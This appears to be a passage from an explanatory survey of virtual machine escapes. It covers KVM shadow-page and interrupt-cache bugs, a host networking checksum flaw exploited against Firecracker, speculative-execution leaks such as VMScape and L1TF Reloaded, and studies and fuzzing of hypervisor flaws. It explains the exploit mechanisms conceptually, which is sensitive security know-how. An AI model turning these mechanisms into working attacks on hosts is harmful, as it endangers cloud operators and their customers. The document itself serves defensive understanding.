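A shadow table is in effect a copy of information that the outer guest can change at any time. KVM normally makes the outer guest's tables read-only, so an attempt to change them causes an exit and KVM can update the copy. Changes can also come from the host, for example when it needs to move a page of memory. To find every shadow entry affected, KVM keeps a reverse map, which lists the entries that lead to each page of the guest's memory.

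Anything out of date in these records is dangerous. If a shadow entry survives after the host has taken a page back, the guest can read or write whatever the host stores in that page next, because the processor allows any access the table permits. If the reverse map still lists a shadow entry after KVM has freed the memory that held the entry, the kernel will later follow the record into memory that now holds something else. This is a use-after-free like the one in Virtunoid, but in the host kernel.

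Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), disclosed by the security researcher Hyunwoo Kim in July 2026, left such a record in the reverse map. KVM saves work by reusing shadow pages, each of which holds a set of entries. Some shadow pages copy one of the guest's page tables, and their entries can point anywhere in the guest's memory. Others represent one continuous block, so an entry's position determines where it points. KVM records this difference as part of the page's "role". When the faulty code looked for a page to reuse, it compared the position in guest memory but not the role, as the one-line fix described in University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* shows.

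KVM could thus reuse a shadow page meant for a continuous block of guest memory to hold an entry that pointed outside that block. *CVE-2026-53359*, in OSV's public database of flaws in open-source software, describes the consequence. For example, the shadow page might represent a block starting at page 1,000 of the guest's memory, while the guest's table sends the entry in position 5 to page 7,000. KVM files its record of that entry under 7,000. When it later removes the entry, it looks for the record under 1,005 (1,000 plus 5) and finds nothing to delete. The record under 7,000 remains after KVM frees the shadow page, so the next routine operation that consults the record uses freed memory.

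According to the OSV entry, the maintainers had also already fixed one way of producing a leftover record, but a second way remained.

Paganini (2026), in *Januscape*, dated the flaw to August 2010 and called Kim's exploit the first publicly documented escape from KVM to work on both Intel and AMD processors. Sources differ on how much an attacker could do. Paganini wrote that a customer could crash a host and "potentially" escape, and Red Hat, in *CVE-2026-53359*, likewise wrote that an attacker might be able to run code on the host. Red Hat rated the flaw Important and said that the attacker needed privileged access inside the guest. Kim has made the stronger claim that a customer who rents one virtual machine could take over the host and all the other guests on it.

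Two Amazon engineers, Alexander Bulekov and Fred Griffoul, had found a related flaw by fuzzing a few months earlier. According to Roy (2026), in *KVM shadow EPT stale rmap use-after-free*, the original code was safe because one function always cleared the reverse map before another replaced a shadow entry. In Linux 5.13, released in 2021, a developer moved one kind of replacement to an earlier point, where it skipped the clearing. The developer reasoned that this case "should be impossible", which would have been true if KVM had detected every change to the outer guest's tables. But read-only protection blocks writes only from the guest's processor. A virtual disk can also write to the guest's memory, and KVM did not detect those writes.

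Roy reported that the flaw let a guest crash the host and corrupt its kernel's memory, and said only that this could help with an escape. The engineers reported the flaw on 4 March 2026. The developers had final patches two days later and made them public on 29 March.

### Zapscape: a check made too early

KVM limits how many shadow pages a guest can use. When a guest reaches the limit, KVM reclaims some of the pages to make room. Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561), which Kim also discovered, was a bug in which KVM did parts of this work in the wrong order.

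Every shadow table has a root, the page where the processor starts its lookup. Before adding an entry, KVM checked that the root was still valid. It then made room for new shadow pages, which could invalidate the root it had just checked. KVM did not check the root again and kept building under it (The Hacker News, 2026). The fix moves the check to after KVM has made room.

The maintainers' explanation in OSV's *CVE-2026-64561* (2026) also shows how long the mistake existed without doing serious harm. KVM had made the check too early since 2008, when it first kept track of invalid roots. Adding entries under an invalid root was not a problem by itself. However, new shadow pages copy the "invalid" mark from the page above them, and in 2020 Linux 5.9 introduced a rule that no invalid page could be on the list of active ones. Other code began to rely on this rule, which the old mistake violated.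 The flaw is therefore eighteen years old if counted from the early check, or six if counted from the new rule. The maintainers said they would deal with the copying of the mark separately.

Kim's *Zapscape* gives the vulnerable period as 8 July 2020 to 21 July 2026, which matches the later count. An attacker needs control of the outer guest's kernel, which cloud customers usually have, and a host that offers nested virtualization. AMD hosts have no further condition, but Intel hosts are vulnerable only if they offer the guest two particular page-table formats. This makes the flaw narrower than Januscape, which is in the same part of KVM.

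Kim published a working demonstration for AMD that ended with a root-owned file on the host. It ran on a processor emulated by QEMU, with a kernel built for the purpose. Kim wrote that an attacker would have to move parts of it into a guest kernel and adapt it to the host's kernel before using it on a real cloud, and considered this "not a difficult task". The demonstration shows that the flaw can lead to full control of a host kernel, but it does not test Kim's judgement of how much work an attack on a particular cloud would take.

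### ITScape: one reference dropped twice

Besides shadow tables, KVM has complicated code for handling interrupts, the signals devices send when they need the processor to respond. Most emulated devices run outside the kernel, but KVM keeps a few that deal with interrupts in the kernel because they have to be fast. On Arm processors, one of these is the Interrupt Translation Service, which works out which processor core should receive a device's interrupt. KVM caches recent translations.

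Several parts of KVM may use the same translation, so KVM counts the references to it and frees its memory when the count reaches zero. Intruder's *CVE-2026-46316* (2026) explains that a race, an error that depends on the timing of events, let KVM drop the cache's reference more than once while clearing the cache. If the cache and other code each held one reference, dropping the cache's reference twice would bring the count to zero, and KVM would free the translation while the other code was still using it.

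Kim published ITScape in June 2026, before Januscape and Zapscape. In *ITScape*, Kim dates the vulnerable code from 25 April 2024 to 5 June 2026 and believes the exploit is the first publicly known escape from KVM on Arm. The flaw affected only Arm hosts. As with the other two, the attacker needed control of the guest's kernel, and the choice of device emulator made no difference.

The public demonstration is weaker evidence than Zapscape's. Kim built it from one of KVM's test programs, which runs on the host and directly sets up some of the conditions that a real attacker would have to create from inside the guest. Kim says a version usable in real attacks exists but has not released it. Outsiders can confirm the flaw, which the kernel's developers patched, and can watch the demonstration take control of a host kernel, but they have to rely on Kim's account for the claim that a guest can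 do all of this alone.

### PwnEscape: a packet that changed after inspection

In October 2026 Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai published an escape that needed no flaw in KVM. It used a flaw in host networking code that handles every packet a guest sends. Yibelo's team found the flaw while studying how much a guest could influence the host kernel outside KVM.

A packet carries a checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect damage in transit. Computing it takes time, so a sender can leave the job to later software or to the network card. A guest with a virtio-net card does this through a short header in front of each packet, which gives the positions where the calculation should start and where the result should be written. The host kernel keeps these two numbers with the packet until it needs them. In *PwnEscape*, Yibelo stresses that they not only describe the packet but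 also authorise the kernel to write to it later.

The host kernel did not make sure that this write would fall outside the packet's IPv4 header, which holds the addresses and lengths the kernel uses to forward the packet. This problem could have been easy to overlook. When the packet arrives, other headers usually come before the IPv4 header, and the kernel later removes or skips them. A position that seems far enough into the packet on arrival may be inside the IPv4 header once those outer headers no longer count.

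If the guest supplied false numbers, the kernel would read and approve the IPv4 header, act on it, and then overwrite two of its bytes while completing the checksum. The code that splits large packets into fragments then read the header again. In the example AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026) describes, the altered length made this code treat a 20-byte header as 60 bytes long. Without touching host memory, the guest had caused the host kernel to misjudge the size of a header in the kernel's own memory, which led to further errors.

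Yibelo demonstrated three effects, but only one of them on a commercial service. The target was Vercel, a web-hosting company that had offered prizes for breaking its sandbox for untrusted code. Vercel runs each customer's code in a separate Firecracker microVM. The evidence for each effect is as follows:

| Effect | On Vercel's live service | On Yibelo's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Reading host kernel memory | Shown, about 32 bytes per packet; Vercel confirmed it | Shown |
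| Crashing the host and every guest on it | Not shown | Shown, with two packets |
| Running code on the host as root | Not shown | Shown, on KVM and Firecracker |

The leak alone counts as an escape. Each packet leaks 32 bytes, so an attacker would need about 33,000 packets to read a megabyte, but could continue for as long as the guest kept sending them. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) relayed Vercel's statement that no report showed anyone reading a customer's files, secrets or application data. A longer attack might still have found some, because kernel memory can contain such data.

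Yibelo set up the laboratory machines to match Vercel's, so the crash and the takeover would plausibly have worked there too. But nobody has shown that they would, and Yibelo said the result was "not a claim of root command execution in any vendor's production environment". An exploit that changes kernel memory often depends on the exact kernel and its settings, and an outsider copying a provider's configuration is unlikely to get every detail right. Testing the crash on the live service would have stopped other customers' sandboxes.

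In November, Yibelo gave more of the evidence for the takeover in *Firecracker VM Escape*. From inside a microVM, the exploit used its access to host memory to take control of the Firecracker process and run code as root on the host, again in a test setup. The guest kept working afterwards. The attack came through the host's network stack, which Firecracker uses like any other program, and changed Firecracker's memory from outside. It did not depend on a mistake in Firecracker, so Firecracker's small set of devices and memory-safe language did not help.

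The flawed code had also been in the kernel for about eighteen years. AlmaLinux, a free Linux distribution, reported that the fix lists two earlier changes as the flaw's origin, one from 2008 that let virtual network interfaces accept virtio headers and one from 2010 that extended checksum offload to another kind of connection. Every kernel AlmaLinux had released contained the flaw. Yibelo says the team found the starting point within three days, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol doing much of the source-code analysis under human direction. That speed suggests the flaw lasted so long because few people had searched that code for ways out of a guest, not because it was especially hard to find.

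### What the PwnEscape patch leaves open

Michael Tsirkin of Red Hat wrote the fix. It checks at five places in the networking code that the checksum numbers do not point into the IPv4 header before the kernel acts on them. Operators have to install it on the host because the attacker controls the guest's kernel.

The maintainers did not present the fix as a complete repair. In their note, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-99999* (2026), they write "We really shouldn't allow such packets in" and call the new check a measure of defence in depth. As of mid-October, a fuller check at the point where packets enter the kernel was "forthcoming" but needed more work. Until that check is added, packets with false numbers can still get in, and safety depends on later code testing for them wherever they matter. The five checks block the known attack but would not stop an attack on other code that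 uses the same numbers without checking them.

Whether such code exists is uncertain. Yibelo believes that PwnEscape belongs to a new class of attacks, in which false checksum data can alter other fields the kernel has already approved. So far, the public evidence for this is one flaw and its consequences. The maintainers plan to reject the packets on entry, which suggests that they, too, would rather not rely on finding every vulnerable place.

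The maintainers rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10. An attacker must already be running code in a guest, so sending packets over the internet is not enough to exploit it. In mid-October, The Hacker News found no reports of real attacks. Vercel had warned other providers before the announcement, but smaller operators had less notice. On 16 October, the day after the news broke, AlmaLinux had patched kernels only for testing and was asking users to try them.

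### Optimisations and old assumptions

Most of these flaws arose where developers had tried to save time or memory. Xen skipped page-table checks that seemed unnecessary, and KVM reused shadow pages, cached interrupt translations and postponed allocating memory for nested guests. Checksum offload saves the guest a calculation. Each of these relies on an earlier result instead of working it out again, and an attacker may be able to exploit that if the result stops being true. ITScape and SYSRET fit this pattern least well. In ITScape, KVM miscounted its references, and in SYSRET, Xen had checked nothing and relied on how one maker's processors behaved.

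A developer can therefore introduce a flaw without writing an incorrect line. The changes behind CVE-2021-29657 and Zapscape were reasonable on their own but dangerous in combination with older code that had been harmless. A reviewer who reads only the new lines will probably miss such a flaw, because those lines break an assumption that code in another file relies on and that may not be written down anywhere. For the same reason, code that has been safe for ten years may become unsafe as the kernel around it changes.

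The repairs also differ in how much they rely on future developers. KVM's private copy of the control block prevents the guest from interfering with those settings. The Zapscape patch, which checks later, works as long as nobody adds another step between the check and the use. The five checks against PwnEscape rely on developers the most, because they will have to remember the danger whenever they write code that completes a checksum.

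An operator can avoid some of this code by turning off nested virtualization. On a host whose processor supports the second translation, KVM normally needs shadow page tables only for nested guests, so turning nesting off prevents guests from exploiting Januscape and Zapscape. It would not have stopped PwnEscape, and a guest that needs a network connection still has to send its packets through code on some host. Kim expects more flaws in KVM to appear and advises operators to set up a sustainable process for patching their hosts.

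## Experiments on processors: reading memory across the boundary

PwnEscape leaked host memory through a mistake in the host's networking code. A guest can read memory outside its virtual machine even when the hypervisor's code has no mistakes, by exploiting the way processors save time. Researchers first showed this in 2018, and processor makers and cloud companies responded with a series of defences. In 2025 two university groups got past those defences. One read a disk-encryption key from QEMU, and the other read a web server's private key from a neighbouring virtual machine on Google's cloud.

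### How discarded work leaves a trace

A processor could carry out hundreds of instructions in the time it takes main memory to deliver one piece of data. Processors avoid much of this wait by keeping recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory close to where the instructions run. They also use speculative execution. When a program reaches a decision whose outcome is not yet known, the processor predicts the outcome from earlier decisions and carries on. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results and goes back to the decision.

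When the processor discards instructions, it restores the values that programs can see, but *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026) explains that those instructions leave traces in caches, predictors and internal buffers. A program cannot look inside a cache directly, but it can tell what is there by timing its own reads, because cached data arrives sooner.

Suppose the hypervisor keeps a list of 100 items, and a guest may ask for any of them by number. The code correctly checks that the number is in range. After many valid requests, the processor predicts that the next one will be valid. If the guest then asks for item 5,000, the processor may briefly read whatever is in memory far beyond the end of the list. The instructions that follow may use this value to choose which of several other memory locations to read, which leaves that location in the cache. The processor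 then detects the wrong prediction and the hypervisor refuses the request, but the guest may be able to work out from timing which location was read, and from that the value.

Spectre works this way, using discarded instructions that belong to software allowed to read the secret. In Meltdown and related attacks, the attacker's own instructions try to read forbidden data, and a vulnerable processor briefly lets them use it before blocking the access.

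### The discoveries of 2018 and 2019

| Discovery | What an attacker could read | Whether it crossed the virtual machine boundary | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown, 2018 | Memory of the kernel the attacker's program ran on | Not for guests behind the processor's second address translation | Kernels removed most of their memory from programs' page tables |
| Spectre, 2018 | Memory that the victim's own code could read | Yes, from guest to host | Developers removed risky code; makers separated the predictions of different programs |
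| L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), also called Foreshadow, 2018 | Data in a core's nearest cache, the L1 | Yes, to the host and other guests | Hypervisors cleared the cache and stopped customers sharing a core |
| Microarchitectural data sampling, 2019 | Data passing through small buffers inside a core | Yes, to the host and other guests | Kernels and hypervisors cleared the buffers |

L1TF was the most direct attack on the hardware barrier. When a page-table entry is marked invalid, the processor stops translating the address. Vulnerable Intel processors still checked whether the L1 cache held data for the address in the entry. In a guest, the processor stopped before it reached the hypervisor's table, so it treated an address the guest had chosen as a real address on the host. The guest could read anything in that core's L1 cache, including another customer's data.

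Intel corrected the fault in later processors. On older ones, a complete software fix means turning off the second translation, which *Rain* (Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues) explains that cloud providers considered too slow. Providers instead tried to keep other people's data out of the L1 cache while a guest was running, by having the hypervisor clear the cache before it resumes a guest. But many cores run two streams of instructions at once, called hyperthreads, which share one L1 cache. Clearing it does not help if another customer's guest is running on the second hyperthread. Providers therefore added core scheduling, which lets guests share a core only if they trust each other.

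The protection against L1TF depends on the combination:

| Defence on a vulnerable processor | What a hostile guest can still read outside its own virtual machine |
|---|---|
| None, or clearing the cache alone | Data of the host and other guests |
| Clearing and core scheduling | Data of the host |
| Clearing and core scheduling, with the second hyperthread idle while the hypervisor runs | Nothing |
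| Clearing, with hyperthreads turned off | Nothing |

Google and AWS used a version of the second combination. It left a short period when the hypervisor ran on one hyperthread while the attacker's guest ran on the other. Linux developers doubted that anyone could exploit this in practice.

### VMScape: reading the device emulator

Processors use a record of earlier jumps, kept in the branch predictor, to predict where a program will jump next. Processor makers had already stopped guests from influencing predictions for the host kernel. TechRadar's *New Spectre-based CPU vulnerability allows guests to steal sensitive data* describes work by Jean-Claude Graf, Sandro Rüegge, Ali Hajiabadi and Kaveh Razavi of ETH Zurich on a gap in this protection. According to their abstract, reproduced by Semiconductor Engineering, a guest on AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors or Intel's Coffee Lake could still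 influence predictions while the host was running an ordinary program, such as QEMU.

The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* attributes the gap to the kernel applying its protection only when it switched from one process to another. A guest and its QEMU belong to the same process, so the processor could go from running the guest to running QEMU with the guest's influence on the predictor intact.

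The researchers' attack, VMScape, made QEMU speculatively run code that left traces of QEMU's memory. SecurityWeek quoted the researchers as saying that on a Zen 4 processor the attack read 32 bytes per second and took 1,092 seconds, about 18 minutes, to find and read a disk-encryption key. SC Media reported that 98.7% of the bytes were correct and that the attack succeeded 43% of the time. An attacker who can try again could still succeed after a failed attempt.

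Kaspersky pointed out that earlier studies of this kind had assumed the attacker already had malware on the host, which made them poor evidence about isolation. VMScape needed only control of a guest and worked against unmodified host software in its default configuration. The experiment read only the memory of a QEMU process, and each guest has its own QEMU process. The attack could expose secrets the provider kept there, but the researchers did not use it to read another guest's memory.

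AMD published a security brief and prepared a software fix. In *VMSCAPE* (2025), Intel said that existing defences could deal with the problem and that its engineers were working with Linux developers to apply them. Linux now clears the branch predictor after a guest has run and before QEMU next runs. The Linux list of affected processors includes several Intel generations besides Coffee Lake, and processors from the Chinese maker Hygon.

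### L1TF Reloaded: reading a neighbour

Hertogh and colleagues, most of them at VU Amsterdam, combined L1TF with a weak form of Spectre. In the list example, the weak form would be code that speculatively reads past the end of the list but then does nothing that reveals the value. Developers had regarded such code as harmless, and it is very common, because almost any checked access to a list can behave this way. Google had tried in 2020 to remove every instance it could find from KVM, but at least one remained.

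The attack, L1TF Reloaded, used this code to make the hypervisor load chosen host memory into the L1 cache while the guest's other virtual processor, running on the second hyperthread, read the cache through L1TF. The hypervisor cleared the cache before resuming the guest, which was too late to prevent the read. Core scheduling even helped the attacker by ensuring that the guest's two virtual processors ran on the same core.

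The researchers rented whole machines from Google Cloud (type N1) and AWS (type C5) through ordinary customer accounts, with both companies' permission. Each machine had an Intel Skylake processor and ran only the researchers' own virtual machines, so no other customer's data was at risk. Neither company told them which host kernel or defences it used.

On Google's machines the attack read about one byte per second. A defence that Google has not made public reduced the share of bytes read correctly the first time to about half, compared with about 95% on AWS and on the researchers' own server. The target was the private key of a web server in another virtual machine, which would let an attacker impersonate the site. The attack obtained the whole key in 25 of 28 runs, taking 14.2 hours on average. It could check its result because the key is built from two large prime numbers, and a wrong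 byte would almost certainly produce a number that is not prime. It also succeeded in all ten further runs alongside virtual machines that kept the memory, disk and network busy, taking 15.2 hours on average.

On AWS the same attack read some of the host kernel's data and revealed that two other virtual machines were present, but it could not read their memory. AWS had removed guest memory from the host kernel's map of physical memory, so the kernel could not load it into the cache even speculatively. Both clouds had the flawed processor and the risky KVM code, but this precaution protected the other guests' memory on AWS.

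Google agreed that the attack directly threatened its customers and paid the researchers more than $150,000. CyberScoop reported that this was the highest reward Google's cloud programme had ever given. Both companies installed a patch that removes the risky code from KVM. Google also introduced address space isolation, which normally keeps sensitive data out of the memory map that KVM uses.

This is strong evidence about production clouds because both companies confirmed that their shared machines use the same hardware and software as the rented ones, and reproduced the attack. But the researchers put the attacker and the victim on the same machine themselves, so the experiment does not measure how hard it would be to get a virtual machine onto a particular victim's host and keep it there for 14 hours. An attacker willing to steal any customer's key would not need to reach a particular victim's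 host.

Neither company's monitoring detected the attack during several months of work, even though Google had watched for some attacks of this type since 2018. The lack of known real attacks is therefore weak evidence that none have happened.

### What a slow leak can carry

At VMScape's rate of 32 bytes per second, reading a 256-bit key (32 bytes) takes one second, and reading a gigabyte takes about 362 days.

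| Experiment | Leak rate | 256-bit key | One gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMScape | 32 bytes per second | 1 second | About 362 days |
| L1TF Reloaded | About 1 byte per second | About 32 seconds | About 32 years |

These times apply only if the attacker already knows where to look and reads every byte correctly. In practice, finding the secret takes much longer than reading it. In L1TF Reloaded, finding the starting point for the reads took an average of 10.9 hours, and finding the victim and its web server took about three more. Reading the key, which is larger than the one in the table, took 0.4 hours.

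Slow leaks therefore threaten small, long-lived secrets, such as keys and passwords, far more than bulk data. An attacker could not copy a customer's database at these rates before much of it had changed, but might obtain the key that protects it. Software flaws are not limited to these rates. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reported that researchers used one to read 127 gigabytes of memory on a host belonging to the cloud company DigitalOcean, which would have taken about 126 years at VMScape's rate.

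Hertogh and colleagues note that even a leak of data that is not secret can supply the randomized addresses an exploit chain needs.

### What the defences cost

The slowdown from clearing the branch predictor to protect against VMScape depends on what the guest does. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel skips the clearing if QEMU does not run before the guest resumes. A guest that uses QEMU's emulated devices heavily should therefore slow down more than one that mostly computes.

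Hertogh and colleagues describe how much the L1TF defences slow a machine but give no figures. They say that cache clearing with core scheduling, which Google and AWS used, is by far the fastest combination that stops one guest from directly reading another's memory. They call the slowdown "significant" when hyperthreads are turned off and "major" when one is left idle whenever the hypervisor runs. Because these alternatives were slower, providers accepted the gap that L1TF Reloaded exploited.

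Removing guest memory from the host kernel's map adds little overhead and protects against undiscovered flaws. Deciding what else to remove is difficult because the hypervisor needs its own data, and disk and network buffers may also hold guests' data. A research system called Quarantine goes further and runs guests and the hypervisor on separate physical cores, but its developers did not report its performance with more than one virtual machine.

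A dedicated machine runs no other customers' virtual machines. The cost depends on how much of the machine the customer can use. The machines in the L1TF Reloaded experiment had 96 virtual processors, and each victim virtual machine needed two, so a customer with one such virtual machine would be renting 48 times the processors it needed. Dedicated hardware does not protect the host's own secrets, so it suits someone who wants to confine an untrusted program and can keep keys and other valuable data off the machine.

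### New processors, new leaks

Replacing old processors would end L1TF, but researchers continue to find similar flaws in newer ones. In 2025 AMD disclosed two that could reveal data inside a core, and said its Zen 5 processors were not vulnerable. In November 2026 it reversed that statement and disclosed a third flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026). By then Google had protected its hosts against attacks between virtual machines and from guest to host, but customers still had to update their guests' kernels to protect programs inside a guest from one another. Neither AMD nor Google reported any real attacks.

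Flaws are also still turning up in older processors. The Xen Project's *x86* (2026), an April advisory, warned that the circuit for dividing fractional numbers in AMD's Zen 1 could reveal data from other guests. Researchers at the CISPA institute in Germany found the flaw with a tool that tests processors without using details of their internal design. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) reviews TDX, Intel's technology for protecting guests from their own host, and describes how a hostile guest could have read the memory of TDX's protective software one bit at a time. Intel's fix makes the processor wait for the result of a check before continuing.

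Other experiments had comparable leak rates but did not cross a virtual machine boundary. MIT News reported in August 2026 that researchers had bypassed Spectre defences on an AMD machine and used an ordinary program to read kernel memory at about five bytes per second. They copied the file containing the root password hash in half their attempts. The same month, The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (2026) described an attack that stole a login token from another customer's program on Cloudflare's hosting service, which does not give each customer a virtual machine. Cloudflare says it has blocked the attack. *SKYFALL*, published in November 2026, describes an attack in the opposite direction, in which privileged software on an AMD host reads guest data that the processor is supposed to protect from it.

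The experiments show that correct hypervisor code is not enough to contain a virtual machine. The KVM code that L1TF Reloaded exploited checked its input properly, and a mathematical proof of that code would have missed the leak if it assumed that the processor revealed nothing about discarded work. VMScape and L1TF Reloaded are escapes only in the sense that they let a guest read memory outside its virtual machine. They did not let it change the host's memory or run code on the host.

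Some processor flaws may let a guest do more than read memory. AMD (2026) disclosed in February that a faulty check in its processors' built-in code, CVE-2025-52534, can let a malicious guest write to host memory. Another flaw, in the part of Zen 2 processors that stores decoded instructions, could make the processor execute the wrong instructions with higher privileges, according to AMD's *CPU OP Cache Corruption*. The Xen Project's *x86* advisory on that flaw, from May 2026, lists "guest to host" among the possible consequences. These warnings from manufacturers and developers are weaker evidence than a working attack, but they mean that an operator cannot assume every processor flaw only lets an attacker read memory.

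## Vulnerability counts and automated testing

Individual cases cannot show how many exploitable flaws a product contains. Researchers have studied that question by sorting published flaws into categories and building tools that search for new ones.

### Ormandy's tests of 2007

Tavis Ormandy of Google tested several virtual machine products in early 2007, expecting to find errors in their emulated devices. He read the source code where it was available and fed random input to the closed-source products (Donaldson, Coull and McLuskie, 2017, *A Methodology for Testing Virtualisation Security*).

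*On virtualisation* (Ormandy, 2007) reported that most of the attacks involved emulated devices. One flaw was a missing check in code that copies rectangles around the display, the same operation that Kortchinsky exploited in Cloudburst two years later. Such an attack would usually need root in the guest, but Ormandy pointed out that drivers often leave the checking to the hardware. When they do, an ordinary program might get bad values to the device through the guest's normal system calls.

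CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response centre, lists 11 CVE entries that cite Ormandy's paper: six for QEMU, two for the emulator Bochs, two for Parallels and one for VMware's products. Even a set this small is hard to count precisely. Three of the QEMU flaws also affected Xen, which used QEMU's device code, so Xen could be counted as having three flaws or none. Only eight of the entries had appeared by the end of May 2007, and the other three appeared in October. The severity scores, which run from 0 to 10, are also inconsistent. An unusual instruction that crashed a QEMU guest scored 2.1, while instructions that did much the same to a Parallels guest scored 6.1.

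### Sorting published flaws by function

Perez-Botero, Szefer and Lee (2013), in *Characterizing Hypervisor Vulnerabilities in Cloud Computing Servers*, searched four public databases and found 59 flaws in Xen and 38 in KVM up to July 2012. Their figures for KVM include flaws in QEMU, such as the one behind Virtunoid. They assigned each flaw to one of 11 functions, which fall into three broad groups:

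| Part of the product | Xen | KVM |
|---|---|---|
| Emulated and paravirtualized devices | 20 (34%) | 15 (39%) |
| Processors, memory, interrupts, VM exits and direct requests to the hypervisor | 18 (31%) | 20 (53%) |
| Management software and add-ons | 21 (36%) | 3 (8%) |

Not all of these flaws allowed an escape. An attacker could start from inside a guest in 42 of the Xen cases and 25 of the KVM cases, and slightly more than half of those needed only an ordinary program, not control of the guest's kernel. In 12 of the Xen cases and nine of the KVM cases, the attacker could get no further than the guest's own kernel. Many of the rest would only crash something. The published tables do not combine these facts, so readers cannot work out how many of the 97 flaws allowed an escape.

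Some of the study's conclusions rest on very few cases. Flaws in the basic management of virtual machines made up 12% of Xen's total (seven flaws) and 5% of KVM's (two flaws). Perez-Botero and colleagues thought this might mean that KVM's design was safer, but Xen had been in use for several years longer. They also argued that flaws in the handling of VM exits could hardly do more than cause a crash, because that code works with simple data, but the KVM escape that Wilhelm described in 2021 began with such an exit.

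About half of the KVM flaws in the table are in the hypervisor's core, but Insinuator's review from the same year found that most known breakouts did not involve the core. Both findings can be true, because flaws in the core may have been common but hard to turn into an escape. Two of the review's seven entries did involve the core, and they were the only ones without public exploit code. One of them was a VMware advisory that covered three separate bugs, so the total of seven depends on whether those bugs are counted separately.

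A year later, Milenkoski, Vieira and colleagues (2014) looked more closely at one part of the core, the hypercall handlers, in *Technical Information on Vulnerabilities of Hypercall Handlers*. A hypercall is a direct request from a guest's kernel to the hypervisor. The researchers searched the CVE databases for hypercall flaws and selected eight as representative, all in Xen because it has the most extensive set of hypercalls. The public reports contained so little detail that they had to work out each mistake from the patch and then trigger it on a test machine.

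The mistakes differ greatly in what they let an attacker do. In one, Xen's developers had written a check that deliberately crashes the whole machine if a condition they thought impossible occurs, and a guest could trigger that condition. In another, they had left out a check on an address to save time, so a guest could make Xen overwrite part of its own memory. The attacker could choose where Xen wrote but not what it wrote, and Xen either crashed or kept running with damaged memory, depending on the location. Milenkoski and colleagues did not try to run code on the host with any of the flaws, and they found no public information about real attacks that used hypercalls.

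Perez-Botero and colleagues counted only two hypercall flaws in Xen. The patches for the two mistakes just described came out in September and December 2012, soon after the researchers' search ended. A category may therefore have few entries because few people have examined it yet.

### How fuzzers find flaws

Fuzzing led Elhage to the Virtunoid flaw. The method is fast because a program generates random inputs without human guidance (Hajnoczi and Oleinik, 2019, *Fuzzing QEMU Device Emulation*). When an input causes a crash, the tester replays it and removes parts until only those needed to trigger the crash are left, which helps developers find the cause.

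Many fuzzers also measure coverage, or how much of the program's code the inputs have run, and build new inputs from those that reached new code. This works well for a program that reads one file and stops. An emulated device is harder to test because it takes requests through several interfaces and keeps state from earlier ones. Restarting the hypervisor after every attempt also takes too long.

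Schumilo, Aschermann and colleagues avoided the restarts in *HYPER-CUBE* (2020) by writing a tiny operating system that runs as the guest and turns a stream of random numbers into device requests. Hyper-Cube does not measure coverage, but it can make billions of requests without a reset. It also needs no access to the hypervisor's code, so it works on closed-source products. A bug it found in VirtualBox's emulated sound card shows why long sequences matter, because triggering it took several requests that were each valid on their own. If the guest asked for a small buffer and later reset the card, VirtualBox cleared the buffer as if it had the default size, overwriting the memory next to it.

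Hyper-Cube found 54 new bugs in six hypervisors, including 23 in QEMU and 11 in VirtualBox. Three years earlier, Donaldson and colleagues had fed random input to the virtual devices of VirtualBox, Hyper-V and VMware ESXi. All three withstood it, and the researchers concluded that the products were more robust than earlier studies had found. The limits of the test probably contributed to that conclusion, at least for VirtualBox.

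A comparison with VDF, an older fuzzer for QEMU's devices, also shows that a fuzzer that stops finding bugs has reached its own limits, and that a different one may still find more. Henderson reports in *Selective Dynamic Analysis of Virtualized Whole-System Guest Environments* that VDF tested 18 devices and produced 1,014 inputs that caused a crash or hang, which revealed bugs in six of the devices. More than 80% of the crashes and hangs came within the first day. Schumilo and colleagues ran Hyper-Cube on 14 of the devices for ten minutes each and found bugs in eight. VDF had found bugs in three of those 14, after running for about two months on most of them.

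Hyper-Cube also took an average of 50 seconds, on a host with KVM, to rediscover VENOM, which had been in QEMU for eleven years. This supports the view that VENOM lasted so long because few people had looked for it. However, the researchers chose flaws they already knew about, so the test is weak evidence of how many harder ones Hyper-Cube would miss. They also left out Xen, ESXi and Hyper-V, partly because Hyper-Cube had limited support for paravirtualized devices such as virtio, which many cloud guests use.

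Later fuzzers reached more of this code. V-Shuttle accounts for how a device's data structures refer to one another, which random data rarely gets right. *From Hypervisor to Container*, a survey by Baviskar, R and Nath (2026), reports that V-Shuttle found 35 previously unknown flaws in QEMU and VirtualBox, 17 of which received CVE numbers. *Hypervisor Testing Research Papers*, an online list, records two searches for flaws in Hyper-V from around 2021. Microsoft's researchers found 11 bugs in Hyper-V's processor emulation, and two researchers from other companies found a flaw with a severity score of 9.9 in its virtual network switch. Perez-Botero and colleagues had left Hyper-V out of their study because they could find only three CVE entries for it.

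### How many of the flaws matter

Few of the bugs that fuzzers report could lead to an escape. Of the 54 bugs that the fuzzer Hyper-Cube found, eight corrupted memory, which is the usual starting point for running code on the host. Another 26 were failures of assertions, which are checks that stop a program when something has gone wrong. These failures crash the guest's own emulator and normally do no other harm.

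Something similar holds for flaws that have CVE numbers. Pan, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Isolation*, classified 134 CVE entries for QEMU from 2019 to 2024 by what an attacker could do to the host process's memory:

| Effect on memory | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Can change a pointer, a stored address that the program will use later | 32 | 24% |
| Can change other data only | 18 | 13% |
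| Cannot change memory | 84 | 63% |

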